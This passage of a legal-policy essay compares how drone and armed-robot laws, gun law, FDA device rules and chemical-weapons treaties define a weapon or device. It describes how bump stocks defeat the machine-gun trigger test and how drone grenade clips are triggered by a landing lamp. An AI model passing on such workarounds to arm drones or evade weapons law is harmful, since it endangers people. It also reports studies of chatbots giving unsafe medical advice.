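Congress borrowed its definition of "dangerous weapon" for drones from a criminal statute about carrying weapons into federal buildings. That definition, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers any "weapon, device, instrument, material, or substance" that somebody uses to cause death or serious bodily injury, or that is "readily capable of" causing it. The only exception is a pocket knife with a blade shorter than two and a half inches. The exception makes sense at a courthouse, where visitors carry small knives for ordinary reasons, but read literally, it also lets somebody fly a drone with a two-inch pocket knife blade attached.

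Section 363 is written as an actuator-based rule, but the words "readily capable of" make it depend partly on consequences. A manufacturer cannot avoid it by renaming a gun or changing its mechanism, because anything that kills as easily is still covered. However, many ordinary loads can kill too. A two-kilogram parcel that falls 100 metres lands at about 44 metres a second, or nearly 160 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance (*v* = √(2*gh*)). Concentrated weedkiller is a dangerous substance. Nobody treats delivery drones and crop sprayers as armed aircraft, presumably because people read "readily" with the load's purpose in mind. If so, the rule also depends on purpose, although its text doesn't say so.

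Section 363 also misses some cases. A drone with nothing attached can injure someone by flying into them, but it is hard to call it "equipped or armed". In a 2022 letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice proposed a new crime that would have covered such cases, knowingly using a drone to cause serious injury or more than $1,000 of damage. The department complained that even a fatal attack with an armed drone would bring a maximum penalty of $25,000 under section 363. Murder laws would still apply to the attacker, so the weak penalty matters most before anyone is hurt, when the owner of an armed drone risks only a fine. Under the proposal, arming a drone would have carried up to ten years in prison. The proposal exempted anything done under the authority of a federal, state, tribal or local government, and drone fights in which the owners agree to the damage.

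More recently, Congress has tried to stop dangerous drones in the air. The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, gives state and local police a way to detect, seize or destroy drones that pose a credible threat, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. The trade site CUAS Hub reported that the bill also proposed stronger penalties for criminal misuse of drones.

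### Two ways to drop fire

In July 2019 the Ohio company Throwflame began selling a flamethrower attachment for drones for about $1,500. It held a gallon of fuel and shot a flame roughly 25 feet. The next month the FAA published *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019), which warned against attaching guns, bombs, fireworks or flamethrowers to drones and gave an email address for requesting relief from the ban. Section 363 forbids only operating an armed drone, so Throwflame could go on making and selling the attachment, while customers who flew it took the legal risk.

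Foresters also routinely drop fire from drones. They do this for prescribed burns, which clear undergrowth so that a later wildfire has less fuel. One system, from the Nebraska firm Drone Amplified, carries hundreds of plastic balls filled with potassium permanganate. It injects each ball with glycol, a chemical found in antifreeze, and drops it before the mixture bursts into flame. The older methods are walking through the brush with a torch and dropping the same balls from a low-flying helicopter. A helicopter crash during a prescribed burn in Texas in March 2019 killed a Forest Service firefighter, so the case for using a drone is strong.

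The wording of section 363 seems to give no reason to count a flamethrower as a dangerous weapon but not a hopper of incendiary balls, since both are readily capable of killing someone underneath. In practice, they differ in whether their use is permitted. The FAA's ordinary small-drone rules also forbid carrying hazardous material, so a private burn contractor needs an exemption, while public agencies can fly under their own authorisations. Before granting permission, the FAA can review the crew's training, the site and the procedures for keeping people away.

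This arrangement is sensible, but it works because an official makes a judgement that cannot be made from the definition alone, and the section gives the administrator no criteria for making it. A farmer who wanted to burn weeds with the Throwflame attachment would have to persuade the FAA that the plan was safe, and could not tell from the statute how to do so.

Section 363 applies only to aircraft, so an armed ground robot does not need the FAA's approval. In 2024 Throwflame, which has also sold a similar flamethrower for drones, began selling the Thermonator, a four-legged robot with a flamethrower on its back, for $9,420. The company suggested using it for wildfire control, snow removal and entertainment. Federal law does not class flamethrowers as firearms, and American export controls on them begin at a range of 20 metres, more than twice the 30 feet (about 9 metres) that the company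 gave for the Thermonator.

### What the states have tried

State legislators have tried to close the gap with bills that cover robots on the ground. Few have become law.

| Measure | What it covers | Main exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota HB 1613 | Police use of armed drones and robots | Less-than-lethal weapons | Signed 28 April 2025 |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Making, selling, possessing or operating an armed robot or drone | Police bomb disposal and emergencies | Passed the House; in a Senate committee in June 2026 |
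| New York A399 | Making, selling or using an armed robot or drone | Aimed at civilians | In an Assembly committee in January 2026 |
| California SB 93 | Operating an armed robot | Officials and government suppliers | Failed 2 February 2026 |

The penalties vary widely. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* provides for up to five years in state prison. *New York law to ban civilians from weaponizing robots*, a report on an earlier version of the New York proposal, lists fines of $25,000 to $100,000. California's bill would have made the offence an infraction with a fine of $100 to $2,000, according to CalMatters.

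Unlike section 363, the Massachusetts bill defines a weapon by what it was designed to do. It covers devices "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury" to a person, and gives firearms, chemical irritants and explosives as examples. The forester's fire balls are probably not weapons under this definition, because their maker designed them to burn brush. The forester would then not need to apply for permission, but the owner of a Thermonator could make the same argument. A New York State Senate bill uses nearly identical words and adds flamethrowers to the examples. It still might not cover the Thermonator, because a court could read the examples as including only flamethrowers designed for use against people.

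The New York bill's definition of a robot also has a gap, because it requires the machine to be capable of "locomotion, navigation, or movement on the ground". The best-known machine of this kind, the rifle mount that STS 3D connected to OpenAI's software, turned and fired but did not travel, so the bill might well not cover it.

Much of the drafting of these bans goes into exceptions. According to CalMatters, an earlier California bill, AB 2681, exempted Defense Department contractors, academic research, bomb disposal, supervised robot competitions without firearms, and guns that fire blanks as film props. Each exemption is reasonable, but together they leave a ban that applies mainly to hobbyists. The California State Senate's analysis recorded a 71–0 vote in the Assembly, support from a privacy group and two robotics trade groups, and no known opposition, but the bill did not become law.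 In Massachusetts the House vote was 155–1, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Legislators evidently find it easy to vote for these bans, but that hasn't been enough to get them enacted.

### The police exception

In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas who had killed five police officers was holding out in a college building. The police drove a bomb-disposal robot up to him with explosives on its arm and detonated them, killing him. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) describes this as the first time American police killed someone with a robot. The case is hard for any rule about attachments, because the robot was of exactly the type that these bills exempt. Bomb squads routinely use such robots to carry explosive charges, but to destroy bombs rather than to kill a person. The Massachusetts exceptions also include emergencies with an imminent threat,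 and the Dallas police could easily have argued that theirs was one.

In 2015 Rick Becker, a Republican legislator in North Dakota, proposed a ban on all weapons on police drones. The law that passed banned only lethal weapons, which made North Dakota the first state to legalise police drones with tear gas, rubber bullets and Tasers, according to WRVO's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015).

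Ten years later, North Dakota considered rules for police robots. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025) include a draft amendment from the bill's sponsor that would have let police use deadly force by robot if it was immediately necessary to save a life, no reasonable alternative existed and, where time allowed, a supervisor approved. Police witnesses objected mainly to other parts of the bill, especially its warrant requirements; one sergeant said getting a warrant took two to three hours. The committee dropped these provisions and voted 12–0 to extend the existing drone law to robots. Its version, published by the Assembly, forbids agencies to authorise a drone or robot "armed with any lethal weapons". A later text from the Assembly defines a less-than-lethal weapon partly as one that does not create "a substantial risk of serious bodily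 injury or death". This adds another consequence test to a hardware rule. Rubber bullets have blinded people, so applying the test requires facts about range and aim.

EFF, an American digital-rights group, wants a ban that includes pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers. One of its examples is Campus Guardian Angel, a company that plans to trial its drones in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. The drones crash into an attacker or shoot irritants. EFF objects that the company's demonstrations use stationary mannequins, and that an attacker who shoots at a small moving drone may hit the people running away behind it. Both objections are about consequences, and they apply even though everyone agrees that the drones are meant to save children.

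By November, Guariglia (2026) had written for the same group, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that no laws protect Americans from police enforcement by armed drones and robots. That is overstated for drones, since Section 363 has no exception for police and the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, has listed Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin as states that ban armed drones outright. It is much closer to the truth for ground robots.

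### What manufacturers promise

Some robot makers have made voluntary pledges where there is little law. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot companies published an open letter pledging not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans "when possible". The letter did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. Boston Dynamics later backed the first Massachusetts bill to ban armed robots (Wessling, 2023, *Massachusetts legislature to consider bill banning armed robots*), and one of its lawyers testified for a successor bill in July 2025. Companies that want to sell walking robots to warehouses have good commercial reasons to keep the public from associating them with weapons.

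In February 2021 the art collective MSCHF bought one of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots, mounted a paintball gun on it and let people drive it around a mock gallery over the internet, in a project called "Spot's Rampage". Boston Dynamics condemned the project and pointed to its terms of sale, which forbid using the robot to harm or intimidate people. MSCHF went ahead with the show, and said the company had offered it two free robots to remove the gun. The terms gave Boston Dynamics grounds to withdraw the warranty, which is a serious loss on a $75,000 robot, but not for a buyer who wanted it for one afternoon.

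Manufacturers have advantages over a software supplier. Boston Dynamics knows that its product is a robot and who bought it, and may see the machine again when it needs repair. Spot needs the weight and shape of its load to keep its balance, so its software has a place to enter them, although the owner supplies the details. OpenAI exchanged speech and text with the STS 3D mount and had no direct connection to the hardware. A manufacturer can also withhold spare parts and updates, or build limits into the firmware, the software stored in the machine. For years, DJI's firmware stopped its drones from taking off near airports. In January 2025 the company replaced most of those blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

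The war in Ukraine has severely tested these powers. DJI says that it makes drones only for civilian use, and in April 2022 it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. Soldiers on both sides have nevertheless used its small Mavic drones in enormous numbers to find targets and drop grenades. One common release clip has a light sensor and opens when the pilot switches on the drone's landing lamp, so DJI's software detects only that the lamp is on. Russian programmers have also circulated modified firmware that removes DJI's limits.

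In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to list DJI as a Chinese military company. He considered DJI's policy against military use irrelevant because its technology had actual military applications.

Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, signed the 2022 letter. Two months earlier, exhibitors at a Russian arms fair had shown a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher. Journalists matched the robot to a Unitree model on general sale. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog carrying a rifle, also apparently a Unitree, in an exercise with Cambodia. Unitree says it does not sell to the Chinese military. That may be true, since the robots could have been resold, and a pledge about a company's own sales does not control resale.

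Companies can also easily withdraw their promises. Skydio, a leading supplier of drones to American police, had a reputation for stopping the military from arming its drones. When asked about this on a podcast in 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said that the company had "gotten some things wrong" and that such bans were "ultimately misguided". EFF's conclusion that police restraint currently depends more on company ethics than on law is fair for much of the country.

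### Designing around a trigger

A law that describes the forbidden mechanism exactly may avoid the vagueness of "readily capable of", but it can miss devices that have nearly the same effect. American gun law is an example. Federal law tightly restricts machine guns, which it defines as weapons that fire more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 people using rifles fitted with bump stocks, attachments that let him fire almost as fast as a machine gun.

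A bump stock lets the rifle slide back and forth inside a casing. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still on a ledge and pushes the barrel forwards with the other hand. Each shot's recoil slides the rifle back, away from the finger, and the trigger resets. The forward push then carries the trigger into the finger again and fires the next shot. This cycle repeats several times a second.

After the Las Vegas shooting, the federal firearms agency classed bump stocks as machine guns, though it had told manufacturers more than ten times that devices like these were legal. Michael Cargill, a gun-shop owner in Texas, handed in two bump stocks and sued. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three.

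Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, took "function of the trigger" to mean how the trigger physically releases the hammer. With a bump stock, the trigger must still reset and move again for every shot, so each function produces one shot. Thomas added that the firing was not automatic in any case, because the shooter must keep pushing the barrel forwards. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, looked at what the shooter does. On her reading, a single pull starts the sequence, and the shooter then only has to hold the finger still and maintain the pressure. She pointed out that an ordinary machine gun also stops if the shooter lets go of the trigger, so the need for continuing effort does not make a weapon non-automatic. She warned that the ruling would help manufacturers evade the law.

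The majority describes the trigger's movement more accurately, but the dissent better explains why the issue matters. Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, came close to admitting this. He wrote that the Congress that passed the definition would probably have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but that the text was clear and Congress could change it.

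Congress has not banned bump stocks. Four days after the Supreme Court's ruling, a Republican senator blocked a bill to do so. In July 2024 a federal judge in Texas applied the Court's reasoning to forced-reset triggers, which push the trigger back into position after every shot so the shooter can fire again almost at once. In May 2025 the Justice Department settled with their manufacturer, Rare Breed Triggers, and let it sell them for rifles but not for pistols. State bans on bump stocks remained in force. Florida's, from 2018, covers devices that make a gun fire faster than a person could fire it unaided. That definition is harder to design around because it depends on the result, although the speed of the fastest competitive shooters makes unaided fire an awkward baseline.

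The federal definition of a machine gun could produce odd results for a robotic gun mount. In *United States v. Camp* (2003), an appeals court held that a rifle was a machine gun because flicking a switch started a small motor that worked the trigger repeatedly. The court treated the switch as the trigger. By that logic, a mount that fired a burst on one spoken command would probably be a machine gun, but one that waited for a new command before each shot probably would not, no matter how quickly another program supplied the commands.

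The robot bills also use a mechanical definition, covering a machine "equipped or mounted with a weapon". That wording suits a drone with a gun bolted underneath, but it may not cover a humanoid robot that picks up a rifle made for people, fires it and puts it down. A court might read "equipped" broadly enough to include this, but after *Cargill* a drafter would do better to add "carrying or firing".

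## How do medical device rules judge a product by its intended purpose?

Medical device law starts with what a product is for, whereas most bans on armed robots depend on something an inspector can see. Two identical products can therefore have different legal status. A company can sell a breathing app to help people relax without asking anyone's permission. If it advertises the same app as a treatment for an anxiety disorder, the app becomes a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may want to review it before it goes on sale.

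The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document on low-risk products, quotes the American statute's definition of a device. Nearly any instrument, machine or similar article, including its parts and accessories, is a device if it is intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. It is also a device if it is intended "to affect the structure or any function of the body", which includes products that treat no disease, such as tanning lamps. Neither part of the definition mentions a power level or a mechanism, so whether a product is a device depends almost entirely on its intended purpose.

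### Evidence of intent

Companies seldom admit to an intention that would lead to months of regulatory review, so the FDA looks for "objective intent", a term from its regulation 21 CFR 801.4. Under that regulation, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), the agency can infer intent from what the people responsible for the label have said or written, from the product's design or composition, and from the circumstances in which they distribute it.

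The words "design or composition" date from a 2021 revision. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), by the law firm Sidley, lists other evidence that the FDA may consider, including internal documents, directions to sales staff, a product's well-known "uses and abuses", and claims that the company never made in public. A marketing plan can therefore count against a company even if no customer ever sees it. American prosecutors prove knowledge in export cases in a similar way, and both approaches have the same weakness, which is that careful companies leave less written evidence.

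Doctors may legally use an authorised device in ways that its maker never tested, and makers usually find out. Under the 2021 revision, the FDA cannot conclude that a company intends an unapproved use "based solely on" the company's knowledge that health-care providers use the device that way. This protection covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted. If a company sells an unauthorised product, the FDA can treat its customers' behaviour as evidence of what the company intended.

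European law relies more on the manufacturer's own words. Regulation 2017/745 defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer states on the label and in its instructions, promotional materials and clinical evaluation. The EU AI Act later adopted a similar definition for AI systems.

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012, under an earlier directive, that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The case concerned ActiveTwo, a system for recording electrical activity in the brain, sold by the Dutch company BioSemi. A competitor, Brain Products, tried to stop the sales because ActiveTwo lacked the certification that medical devices need. BioSemi replied that it had not intended the system for medical use. Under this ruling, a hospital and a psychology department could buy recorders with the same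 electrodes and amplifiers, and only the hospital's would need certification as a medical device.

### The wellness exemption

In December 2016 Congress exempted software from medical device rules if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Other wellness products have weaker protection. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that they depend on enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against them. The agency can reverse that choice without an act of Congress.

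The FDA revised its wellness guidance on 6 January 2026. To qualify under it, a product must have only wellness uses and present a low risk. The guidance gives examples of claims that qualify and claims that don't, and many of the pairs could describe the same product.

| Subject | Wellness claim | Claim outside the wellness category |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Helps with weight-loss goals | Treats or diagnoses obesity |
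| Stress | Promotes relaxation | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| Computer game | Improves concentration | Diagnoses or treats autism |
| Muscles | Increases muscle size | Treats muscle atrophy |

A maker can mention a disease and still qualify for the exemption, depending on the wording. The FDA accepts claims that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic condition or "may help living well with" one, provided that doctors generally accept the connection. An app that records sleep and exercise can therefore refer to anxiety as long as it doesn't offer to treat it. Claims to increase the flow of "qi" energy also qualify. The FDA does not vouch for any of these products, and under the exemption, a vague promise oddly gets less scrutiny than a specific, testable one.

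The low-risk condition adds a hardware test to an exemption based on purpose, so a maker cannot qualify through wording alone. A product fails if it pierces the skin, needs a surgeon to implant it, or uses technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people without specific controls. The FDA gives the example of a laser sold to rejuvenate the skin and make users more confident in their appearance. Both are wellness claims, but the product does not qualify because lasers can burn skin and eyes. A glucose sensor sold for learning about nutrition also fails, because its tiny needles penetrate the skin.

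### Software that advises doctors

The same act of Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which helps doctors and nurses make decisions about patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains the four criteria that such software must meet to be exempt.

The first two criteria concern data. The software must not analyse medical images or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments, and it must work with the kind of medical information that doctors ordinarily discuss. A program can use a radiologist's written report, but it becomes a device if it measures the suspicious spot in the scan. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, while repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a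 continuum between the two.

The third criterion requires the software to support a health professional's judgement with recommendations, not replace or direct it. The fourth requires that the professional be able to review the basis for each recommendation. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion because its user is unlikely to have time for that review. The agency also worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure.

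Software that offers doctors a single answer used to fail the third criterion. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change to this criterion perhaps the most substantive in the new guidance, and a bit confusing. The FDA still considers software with a specific output or directive to be a device, but it now intends not to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review notes that the FDA staunchly defended some of its stricter positions as recently as January 2025, when it rejected a petition against them.

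Under the new policy, the FDA does not intend to oversee a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a device that the FDA intends to oversee. Both programs have the same purpose, but a mistake in the 24-hour prediction could hurt someone sooner. The FDA also treats software that makes such recommendations to patients as a device, although its other policies exempt some of that software from enforcement.

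### A blood pressure estimate on a wristband

WHOOP, an American maker of fitness wristbands, tested the limits of the wellness exemption in May 2025 with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. The user calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff. The wristband then estimates the user's blood pressure each morning from heart rate, variation between heartbeats and blood flow during sleep, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. WHOOP trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions.

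The company told the FDA that the feature was intended for wellness, not diagnosis. The agency rejected this defence in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July, arguing mainly that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with" the diagnosis of high or low blood pressure, whatever the seller says. The agency had authorised other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention those conditions either.

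The FDA also used WHOOP's words and design as evidence. The company's website had promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the app showed the result on a gauge with green, yellow and orange zones indicating a target range. The agency did not think WHOOP's disclaimers outweighed the design, and people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The FDA treated this use as evidence too, which the 2021 regulation allows when a product is unauthorised.

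WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, called the letter "regulatory overreach" and pointed out that similar heart-rate and breathing features were allowed as wellness products, according to Fitt Insider's *WHOOP, FDA Clash Over Wellness Wearables* (2025). The device lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, also called the letter aggressive and noted that the health secretary had told Congress less than a month earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

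Ahmed's comparison is a good one. Heart rate also has medical uses, so a medical association alone can't explain why the FDA objected to blood pressure estimates but tolerated heart rate readings. Although the dispute was formally about intent, the agency's strongest reason was a consequence, the harm described in its letter. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, which often has no symptoms, and delay treatment that would prevent a stroke. "Providing blood pressure estimation is not a low-risk function," the FDA wrote.

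Less than six months later, the FDA had largely changed its position. Its January 2026 wellness guidance gives the example of a wrist-worn product that measures blood pressure with an optical sensor to assess activity and recovery. It counts as a low-risk wellness product if the maker has validated the readings and makes no claims that imply clinical use. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026) of 17 June, the FDA told WHOOP that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified", citing both the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling. SGB Media reports that WHOOP kept the feature running throughout, although many experts had advised removing it.

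The validation condition addresses some of the FDA's earlier concern, because an accurate wristband is less likely to give false reassurance. WHOOP must check that its numbers are accurate, but under the guidance it can't advertise them as "medical or clinical grade" or claim clinical accuracy. The guidance allows a wellness product to suggest seeing a health professional about an unusual reading, as long as the message doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. A blunter warning might help a user with dangerously high blood pressure, but it would make the wristband a regulated device again.

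### For research only

Some sellers deny a medical purpose on the label. American rules require the words "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures" on certain laboratory products that are still at the research stage. The label is legitimate because scientists need to buy test kits and chemicals not yet approved for patients. But a laboratory can use the same kit on patients' samples, and the supplier may know it.

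In 2011 the FDA proposed that suppliers stop selling such products to laboratories that they knew were using them for diagnosis. In its final guidance, in 2013, the FDA dropped that demand and instead considered all the circumstances of distribution, such as whether a supplier advertised the product to clinical laboratories or helped them set up tests for patients. Suppliers no longer had to monitor how their customers used the products, but they could also keep selling them for diagnosis fairly freely if their sales staff avoided openly promoting that use.

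Sellers of unapproved drugs have used the label more crudely. In December 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to several websites selling weight-loss peptides for "research" only. The sellers' pages described what the products did in the human body, which made the cases fairly easy. A seller who posted only the chemical name and a price would be harder to catch. The FDA's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) revised the rules for drugs and devices together, so the agency can consider evidence beyond the label in much the same way for both.

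### Chatbots that give medical advice

General-purpose language models are harder to judge by this test, because their makers can sincerely disclaim medical use and the models will still give medical advice. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter studied this problem in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (*npj Digital Medicine*, March 2025). Weissman explained the study in an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

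The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They wrote messages as a clinician who describes a case, asks for advice and then asks again as the patient's condition changes. They gave the models one or several examples of answers that would keep software outside the device definition, and they based their scoring on the FDA's guidance on decision support. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they ran every combination of inputs five times.

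Both models still gave advice that would have made them medical devices, across many clinical settings and most often in emergencies. For a likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could reasonably do. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, but those are tasks for a trained clinician.

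A maker's claims are therefore of little use in predicting what such a model will do. An ordinary blood pressure monitor has a fixed function, so its label describes it fairly well, but a language model answers nearly any question, and the instructions in this study did not reliably limit its answers. A hospital that bought one expecting it only to summarise guidelines could also get emergency treatment orders from it.

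The study is limited as evidence for stricter rules because the cases were simulations, the models are now old, and "device-like" depends on a non-binding FDA document. Weissman himself criticised that document for assuming, without clear definitions or much evidence, that clinicians cannot adequately review advice in a time-critical emergency. The January 2026 guidance might also change how a researcher would score some answers, since the FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if it is the only appropriate one. But the FDA has kept its position on urgent decisions, so the finding about emergencies still matters.

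There is also a case for letting the models answer, because telling a bystander to start chest compressions may save a life. Refusing in that situation so that the model isn't regulated as a device would do harm. Weissman suggested that regulators could require better ways to keep models within their approved use, create an approval route for general decision support, or set different rules for clinicians and bystanders. The second option would suit language models best, but he doubted that anyone yet knew how to show that such a broad product was safe.

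*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that warnings became less common in answers to medical questions and images over several generations of models. According to *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, 72% of physicians reported using AI in practice in 2026, much of it on consumer tools that nobody had validated as medical devices.

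OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, a day after the FDA published its two revised guidance documents. It lets people upload their health records and helps them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI said in its announcement that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Digital Health Insights pointed out that the FDA's revision did not directly address consumer health chatbots.

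Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, soon tested how well ChatGPT Health judged urgency. They wrote 60 cases in 21 specialties and tested each in 16 contexts, for a total of 960 conversations. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that the chatbot sent 52% of true emergencies to delayed outpatient care, sometimes after recognising the warning signs in its own explanation. A person who followed that advice could be badly hurt despite the disclaimer.

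*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), by two Harvard students, argues that medical device law already covers ChatGPT Health. People will predictably ask it about symptoms such as a lingering cough. If OpenAI has not built in guardrails against this, the students argue, that omission is part of the product's design, which the FDA can treat as evidence of intent.

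That argument goes too far if it means that a company intends every foreseeable use it fails to block, because then the maker of a search engine also intends diagnosis. The argument is much stronger for ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI put "Health" in the name and invited people to upload medical records. The WHOOP letter also supports it, since explaining a patient's test results is at least as closely associated with diagnosis as a number on a wristband. But the FDA later backed down in that case, and no judge ruled on the agency's reasoning.

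Regulators and lawyers in Europe disagree about how much weight to give a maker's own description of its product. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, takes the narrower view. Its *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) says that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model someone has adapted or directed towards medical purposes probably is one. The Austrian law firm DORDA writes in *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* that a chatbot that analyses symptoms or suggests diagnoses is a device in the EU however its maker markets it. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, make a similar case for regulating chatbots that act like therapists, citing documented harms including suicides.

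DORDA's position is good policy for a product built to assess symptoms, but it is hard to reconcile with the regulation's definition, which refers to what the manufacturer says in its materials. BioSemi won on much the same point. A regulator can still argue that a chatbot's instructions and advertising show a medical purpose despite the disclaimer. The regulator would probably need a different rule for a general model with no such materials.

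### Products that Europe regulates by type

The EU has written a different kind of rule for some physical products. Coloured contact lenses can scratch or infect an eye just as corrective ones can, but a maker who sells them for fancy dress has no medical purpose. Annex XVI of Regulation 2017/745 brings such products under the device rules anyway. It lists six groups:

- contact lenses and other items that go into or onto the eye
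- products that surgeons place in the body to change its shape or hold parts of it in place, apart from tattooing products and piercings
- fillers for the skin or mucous membranes, such as those injected into lips
- equipment for removing or destroying fat
- lasers and other equipment that uses intense light or similar radiation on the skin, for example to remove hair or tattoos
- equipment that stimulates the brain with electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull

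These descriptions still include what the product is for, so a laser for cutting steel is not on the list. But the maker can no longer avoid the rules by denying a medical purpose. Because no patient benefits medically, makers have to follow common specifications, which are technical rules, mostly about managing risks, that the European Commission adopted in 2022. The Commission also put non-medical brain stimulators in the highest risk class for devices. It can add other groups of products to the annex if their characteristics and risks are similar to those of medical devices.

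The United States had less need for this fix because its definition of a device already covers products that affect the body's structure or function. But the FDA had treated decorative contact lenses as cosmetics, so in 2005 Congress declared all contact lenses to be devices, whatever their sellers claimed.

Regulating by type works well for these products because the danger comes from the object itself. A hair-removal laser can burn the eye in a beauty salon as easily as in a clinic, and an inspector can recognise it in either place. Anthropic's usage policy likewise treats AI-controlled hardware that acts on the human body as a separate category. But Annex XVI is hard to use as a model for chatbots or blood pressure estimates, which cause harm by leading someone to do the wrong thing. Listing "software that answers questions" would cover far too much, and any narrower description would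 soon have to refer to the software's purpose.

### Why lawmakers keep the test

Doctors use phone torches to check patients' pupils, and hospitals keep records in ordinary spreadsheets. If any medical use made a product a device, the makers of phones and spreadsheets would need approval for uses they never planned, and many general tools would become more expensive or disappear from hospitals. A test based on the maker's purpose lets companies sell these tools without that approval. It also lets a company decide before the first sale whether its product is a device, because it knows what it plans to advertise.

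A company that sells an existing product for a new purpose can become responsible for that use. Under 21 CFR 801.4, a distributor who intends a different use from the original maker's has to supply labelling for that use. So if a start-up sells a general language model as a symptom checker, the start-up takes on the duties of a device maker, and the model's developer doesn't automatically share them. This division is sensible because the start-up chose the patients and the claims and is better able to test the product against them.

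In many markets, a company that denies a medical purpose also loses much of its potential business with hospitals and insurers, which often want an authorised device. This gives companies a reason to be honest even without inspectors. They lose less business when customers already know what the product can do. People can learn without advertising that a chatbot will discuss a rash, and someone buying a camera-guided mount "for irrigation" can see what else would fit on it.

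## How does weapons law tell a weapon from a tool?

A company usually has some reason to tell regulators what a medical device is for, but a government with a secret weapons programme has no reason to reveal its purpose and can describe almost everything in it as industry, research or defence. The drafters of weapons treaties have therefore looked for definitions that still work when the owner lies. Different treaties define weapons by the owner's purpose, the designer's purpose, physical features or what sets the weapon off.

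### Chemicals with peaceful uses

Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and the German army released it as a poison gas at Ypres in 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, classifies such substances by their intended purpose. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and its great advantage is that it covers chemicals nobody has invented yet.

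Inspectors cannot observe a purpose, so the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, and plastics makers now use it as an ingredient. At a plastics factory, an inspector can compare the amount of phosgene produced with the amount of plastic shipped. Several tonnes in cylinders at a site that makes no plastic would need an explanation, whatever purpose the owner claimed. The test works less well in a country with a large chemical industry, where a legitimate factory might hold enough phosgene to hide a military stock.

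The legal status of a tear gas canister can depend on who uses it. Police may use tear gas to control riots, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies from using it as a method of warfare. A North Dakota police drone can therefore carry tear gas that an army drone could not use in battle.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar rule, which bars states from holding germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. But the treaty created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Even a well-drafted purpose test can fail if nobody is allowed to inspect what states hold.

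### What the chemical lists add

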